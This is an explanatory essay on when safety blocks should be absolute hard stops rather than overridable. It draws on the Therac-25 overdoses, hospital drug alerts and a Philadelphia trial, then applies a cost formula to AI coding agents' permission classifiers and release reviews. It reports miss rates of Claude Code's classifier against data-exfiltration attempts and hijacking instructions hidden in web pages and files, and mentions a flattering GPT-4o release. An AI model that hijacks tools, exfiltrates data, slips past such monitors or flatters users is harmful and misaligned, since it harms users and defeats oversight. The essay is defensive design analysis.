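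High override rates don't prove that staff were careless. In the allergy review, between 0% and 6% of overrides led to an adverse event, depending on the study, so most of the alerts were probably false alarms. But staff who see mostly false alarms may dismiss a real one. Abu Esba and colleagues began their project after a prescriber, a pharmacist and a nurse all bypassed the same allergy alert and the patient came to harm.

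### The Therac-25 accidents

The Therac-25 was a radiotherapy machine that treated tumours with electrons or X-rays. To produce X-rays, it needed an electron beam about 100 times as strong as the one for electron treatment, and a turntable had to move a metal target and a filter into the beam's path. The strong beam could kill the patient if it came on with the turntable in the wrong position.

The Therac-20 had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks that kept the beam off when something was wrong. For the later Therac-25, the manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, relied mostly on software to do this. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reports that six patients received massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987.

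Some errors caused a "treatment suspend", which forced the operator to reset the machine completely. Others caused a "treatment pause", after which the operator could press the P key to proceed, up to five times. The error messages were often cryptic, such as "Malfunction 54", which the manual didn't explain. A therapist at one clinic reported that the machine showed about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. One operator involved in an overdose testified that she had become insensitive to malfunctions, since most did not affect patients' safety. She had also learned in training that the machine had so many safety mechanisms that an overdose was virtually impossible.

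At a clinic in Hamilton, Ontario, the machine stopped after five seconds and displayed "no dose". The operator pressed P four times, and each time the machine stopped again with the same display. An AECL technician later estimated that the patient had received 13,000 to 17,000 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation), compared with about 200 in a typical treatment.

In March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, saw "Malfunction 54" and a reading that suggested the patient had received far too little radiation, so she pressed P to proceed. The patient had already felt a burning shock and was getting up from the table when the second dose hit him. The operator could not see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken. He died of complications five months later.

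However, the P key explains only part of the harm, and Leveson and Turner call the user interface "really a side issue". Simulations suggested that the first Tyler patient could have received up to 25,000 rads in less than a second, before any message appeared. Three weeks later, the same operator saw "Malfunction 54" again and ran to her patient without pressing P, but he also died. Forcing a full reset after every error would have prevented the repeat doses, but preventing the first dose required a block that acted before the beam came on.

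The Therac-20's software contained the same fault that caused the Tyler deaths. A physicist at the University of Chicago noticed that new students kept tripping the machine's fuses and breakers, and he eventually traced this to the fault. The fault was only a nuisance because the protective circuits had kept the beam off.

Regulators had asked for a stricter block before the Tyler accidents. In November 1985, the Canadian radiation authority told AECL to make the machine suspend treatment after a dose-rate malfunction. AECL instead cut the number of times an operator could press P from five to three, so an operator could still resume treatment by pressing it once. The company's final plan, in July 1987, made every interruption related to dose measurement a full suspension and added independent hardware protection.

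A block can also fail without anyone overriding it. The Therac-25's software used a counter to decide whether to check the turntable. The counter could only go up to 255, so it returned to zero on every 256th pass, and zero meant "no check needed". In January 1987, an operator in Yakima, Washington, pressed a button just as the counter reached zero, and the beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then insisted on a hardware interlock. Leveson warns in *The Therac-25*, a retrospective written about 30 years after the accidents, that software often controls the hardware backups that remain.

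Trust in a block can also make people less willing to believe that something has gone wrong. An earlier patient at Yakima had developed a striped burn on her hip. AECL had recently modified the machine and claimed the change made it at least 100,000 times safer. The hospital's physicist later wrote that this was why the staff had not believed the machine could have overdosed her.

### A hard stop on two drugs

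Taking warfarin, which prevents blood clots, with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole makes bleeding much more likely. *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes a trial at two Philadelphia hospitals that tested a nearly hard stop on prescribing the two together.

The researchers randomly assigned 1,971 doctors and nurse practitioners to two groups. In one group, the computer refused an order for the second drug. Clinicians could get around the block by calling the pharmacist or by stating that the antibiotic was to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia, which they did for only seven alerts. In the other group, a pharmacist phoned the clinician about the risk, as was already the hospital's practice.

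| | Nearly hard stop | Pharmacist's phone call |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts, or orders that would have triggered one | 194 | 148 |
| Clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes | 57% | 13.5% |
| Clinician reordered it | 43% | 86.5% |

The block halved the share of orders that clinicians retried. Strom and Schinnar say the hard-stop group was 88% less likely to reorder, but that figure is a reduction in odds, not in probability. The effect was strongest in the first three months and then steadily declined, though the groups still differed at the end.

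The hospitals' ethics board ended the trial early because the block had interfered with the treatment of four patients. One got the antibiotic three days late, and another, who was critically ill, did not get it as a preventive treatment. The other two got warfarin late, one by a day and one by three days. The patients' records showed no infection or clot that the delays could have caused, but the board considered the risk too serious. Before the trial, the board had questioned whether it was ethical to leave the control group without the block.

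By a rough calculation, the block prevented about 85 reorders, or about 21 for each patient whose treatment it disrupted. Whether that was worth the disruption depends on how many of those 85 orders would have caused bleeding, which the trial did not measure. The 194 alerts also involved only 52 patients, so some patients had more than one alert. The researchers looked for delays that the block had caused, so the trial doesn't show how many delays occurred under usual practice.

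Staff at some other hospitals have accepted hard stops well, according to HealthITAnalytics' account of a systematic review by Powers and colleagues. One study in the review attributed this to how rarely the blocks appeared. Powers and colleagues concluded that hard stops have an important role, but that hospitals should involve users in the design and check carefully for harm.

### When a hard stop is worth its cost

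The choice between a hard stop and a block that the reviewer can override depends on five quantities:

- p is the share of blocked cases that are truly dangerous.
- H is the harm if a dangerous case goes ahead.
- D is the cost of stopping a legitimate case.
- m is the share of dangerous cases that the reviewer would let through.
- f is the share of legitimate cases that the reviewer would stop anyway.

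If the reviewer can override the block, the average loss per blocked case is p·m·H + (1 − p)·f·D. The first part comes from dangerous cases that the reviewer lets through and the second from legitimate ones that the reviewer stops. With a full hard stop, no dangerous case goes ahead but every legitimate one stops, so the average loss is (1 − p)·D. The hard stop is therefore better when:

p·m·H > (1 − p)(1 − f)·D

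The table shows how many times larger than D the harm must be for a hard stop to be worthwhile, assuming the reviewer would stop 5% of legitimate cases.

| Share of blocked cases that are dangerous | Reviewer lets through 80% of dangerous cases | Reviewer lets through 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 118 times | 470 times |
| 20% | 4.75 times | 19 times |
| 50% | 1.2 times | 4.75 times |

A hard stop makes most sense where the block is usually right and reviewers are usually wrong to override it. If reviewers are careful, the potential harm must be much greater to justify removing their discretion.

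Reducing a block's false alarms can help more than catching every danger. Suppose one in 1,000 of an agent's actions is dangerous. The fast filter in Claude Code's auto mode wrongly flags 8.5% of ordinary actions, so only about 1% of the actions it flagged would be dangerous. Making its blocks impossible to override would be worthwhile only if a dangerous action were about 108 times as bad as a wrong block. The full classifier misses more dangerous actions but wrongly blocks only 0.4% of ordinary ones. About 17% of its blocks would be right, so a dangerous action would need to be only about six times as bad as a wrong block.

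Abu Esba and colleagues narrowed their allergy block for a similar reason. It applies only if the patient has had a severe reaction to the same ingredient. They left out related drugs because many people who are allergic to penicillin can safely take similar antibiotics. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* recommends making alerts more interruptive for more critical risks.

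D is lower when the reviewer has an easy alternative to overriding the block. If software blocks a reply that gives a painkiller dose above the leaflet's maximum, the reviewer can correct the dose and send the reply a minute later. The doctors in Philadelphia sometimes had no equally good substitute for the antibiotic.

Letting a second person lift the block is often a good compromise. Suppose a block stops 1,000 requests, 200 of them dangerous, and the first reviewer behaves as in the middle column of the table. Suppose also that the second person approves half of the dangerous requests that reach them and refuses 5% of the legitimate ones.

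| Who can lift the block | Dangerous cases that go ahead | Legitimate cases stopped |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer alone | 160 | 40 |
| The reviewer with a second person's approval | 80 | 78 |
| Nobody | 0 | 800 |

Adding the second person prevents 80 dangerous cases but causes 38 more wrong stops. With the second person in place, a full hard stop would be justified only if a dangerous case did more than about nine times as much harm as a wrong stop. This calculation ignores the time the second person would spend considering 920 requests. It also assumes that they use their own judgement. If they sign whatever a colleague sends, the block only delays the request.

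The rule requires estimates of m and f. A company could get them by planting dangerous cases and verified sound ones among the blocked items and recording what reviewers do with each.

### Actions that Claude Code never approves

When the auto mode classifier blocks an action, the user can often authorise it by asking for it clearly. Anthropic has added "hard denies", a category of actions the classifier should never approve. It covers data exfiltration, such as sending a company's code or passwords to an outside service. Organisations can add their own hard-deny rules, which apply even when users request the action.

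The rule is a hard stop only for the agent. A user who still wants to send the data can leave auto mode or run the command themselves, without anyone else's approval.

A user who runs a blocked command personally lets one action through, but a user who leaves auto mode to get past the block loses the classifier's protection for every later action until they switch back. Leaving auto mode also restores any broad rules the user had written, which auto mode sets aside. Many users have rules that let the agent run any Python code, so for them leaving auto mode could let through commands that nobody checks.

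The hard deny also works only if the classifier recognises the action. In March, Anthropic reported that the classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside. The safety research organisation Apollo Research later tested the classifier by inserting attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened it in response, cutting the share of attacks it missed from 12% to 7%. Those attacks were more malicious than an agent's ordinary mistakes, so the rates don't show how often data leaks in practice.

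After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. By then the agent may be repeatedly trying to do something dangerous, and Anthropic's testers approved most dangerous commands when asked. Seeing that the classifier has just blocked several actions might make the user more careful, but the experiment didn't test this. If no user is present, Claude Code ends the session, which is much closer to a hard stop.

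OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar choice between "Auto-review" and "Full Access" modes. Anthropic paid Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, to test both companies' agents against instructions hidden in web pages and files and meant to hijack them. With GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.8% of 720 attacks succeeded under Auto-review and 19.0% under Full Access. With three Claude models, no attacks succeeded in auto mode, and an average of 0.09% succeeded with Claude Code's permission checks switched off.

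Turning off the checks therefore reduced protection much more in one product than in the other. Anthropic had an interest in the result, and OpenAI updated Auto-review after the test.

### When people switch the checks off

By June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Clicking "don't ask again" is much milder than switching off the checks, so the figure overstates how many people had abandoned them. The share of users with their own rules for skipping prompts was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Gusto, a payroll software company, adopted auto mode partly because prompt fatigue was pushing its engineers towards switching off all the checks.

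*Workarounds Emerging From Electronic Health Record System Usage* (Blijleven, Koelemeijer and colleagues, 2017) describes the same problem in hospitals, where staff use informal workarounds when record systems get in the way of their normal work, sometimes putting patients at risk. None of this evidence comes from an experiment that varied how often a check interrupted people, so it doesn't show how much interruption leads them to avoid the check.

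The decision rule can include this reaction. Let b be the share of cases in which a hard stop leads someone to switch off the check, so that the action goes ahead whether or not it is dangerous. The hard stop is then better when:

p·(m − b)·H > (1 − p)(1 − b − f)·D

This example assumes that 20% of blocked cases are dangerous, and that reviewers who can override the block would approve 80% of the dangerous cases (m = 0.8) and stop 5% of the safe ones (f = 0.05). If nobody switches off the check, a hard stop is justified only when letting a dangerous case through does at least 4.75 times as much harm as stopping a safe one. The threshold rises to 5.2 times if people switch off the check in 30% of cases, and to seven times at 60%. At 80%, no harm is large enough to justify the hard stop, because people who switch off the check let through as many dangerous cases as the reviewers would have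 approved.

A hard stop can do more harm if one switch turns off every check. A developer who can't override a block on sending data outside might use that switch, which would also disable the checks that prevent an agent from deleting a database. Software should therefore let people bypass one block without losing the others.

### Exceptions for emergencies

Some blocked cases are both risky and urgent. Leveson and Turner report that when the FDA recommended in February 1987 that clinics stop routine use of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, it allowed an exception if a patient's need outweighed the risk. Clinics using the exception had to be extremely cautious and follow the operating instructions strictly. A complete ban would have prevented further overdoses but could have denied treatment to people with cancer.

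An emergency exception must also work quickly, so the person facing the block has to recognise the emergency and be able to promptly reach someone who can lift the block. In the Philadelphia trial, the alert told clinicians to contact the pharmacy if a patient urgently needed the antibiotic, yet one patient waited three days for it.

The allergy block in Saudi Arabia lets a second prescriber approve a blocked drug, and the system then automatically orders an emergency kit in case of a severe allergic reaction. The hospitals plan to check for two years whether staff cancelled and approved the right orders. Severe reactions occur in only about 19 per 100,000 uses of antimicrobial drugs in these hospitals, so a shorter period might include too few to judge.

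An AI company could use the same idea when it lifts a block on an agent's action. For example, the software could back up a database before a developer deletes it in an emergency. The exception could cover only that command and expire afterwards, so nobody has to remember to restore the check.

If an approver grants nearly all requests for exceptions, the block may be stopping too many legitimate cases, or the approver may no longer be reading the requests. An expert could recheck a random sample of the requests to find out which.

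### Who can overrule a release review?

In a release review, a block is usually a person's objection, which someone more senior can overrule. OpenAI's testers had doubts about the flattering version of GPT-4o, but they had no power to block the release, and the company launched it.

AI companies' safety frameworks specify who makes the final decision. The versions described here are from 2025 and illustrate different arrangements, but companies revise these documents often, so the current rules may differ.

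Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI staff reviewed the evidence and made a recommendation. The chief executive or a delegate made the final decision and could accept the remaining risk. The board could reverse that decision. The framework called for internal records of the group's recommendations and reasoning.

Anthropic's 2025 Responsible Scaling Policy, since replaced, required the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer to decide jointly whether to go ahead. Before proceeding, they had to share the decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects some of the directors. Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework required a corporate governance body to accept the safety case (a structured argument that the risks are acceptable) before a general release, but did not name one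 person with the final say.

None of these arrangements was a full hard stop. At OpenAI, the safety group's advice worked more like a warning to the chief executive, although the board could intervene. Anthropic's policy resembled a block that two people must agree to override, but one was the chief executive and the other also worked for the company.

The decision rule applies to releases too, but the person who can overrule an objection often bears the burden of a delay and little of the harm from a dangerous release. Suppose an objection has a 20% chance of being right, a needless delay does harm D, and a dangerous release does harm 20D. Releasing has an expected harm of 4D and waiting has an expected harm of 0.8D, so the company should wait. A manager who counts only a tenth of the harm from a dangerous release would put the expected harm of releasing at 0.4D and approve the release.

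This is an argument for giving the power to overrule reviewers to someone who doesn't gain from the launch, such as a committee of independent directors. If reviewers had an absolute veto, a false alarm could delay a useful product for months.

Whoever decides, the company needs a record, made at the time, of the reviewers' objection, the evidence for it, who overruled it and why, and what would later show that the objection was right. Without one, investigators may never learn the reasons for a decision, as happened with the second FBI examiner in the Mayfield case.

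Over time, a company could use the records to estimate how often its managers overruled objections that turned out to be right, though most companies release too few models for a precise estimate. If managers overruled ten objections that each had a 20% chance of being right, there would be about an 11% chance that all ten were wrong. If that happened, the managers could conclude that they had judged all ten releases well.
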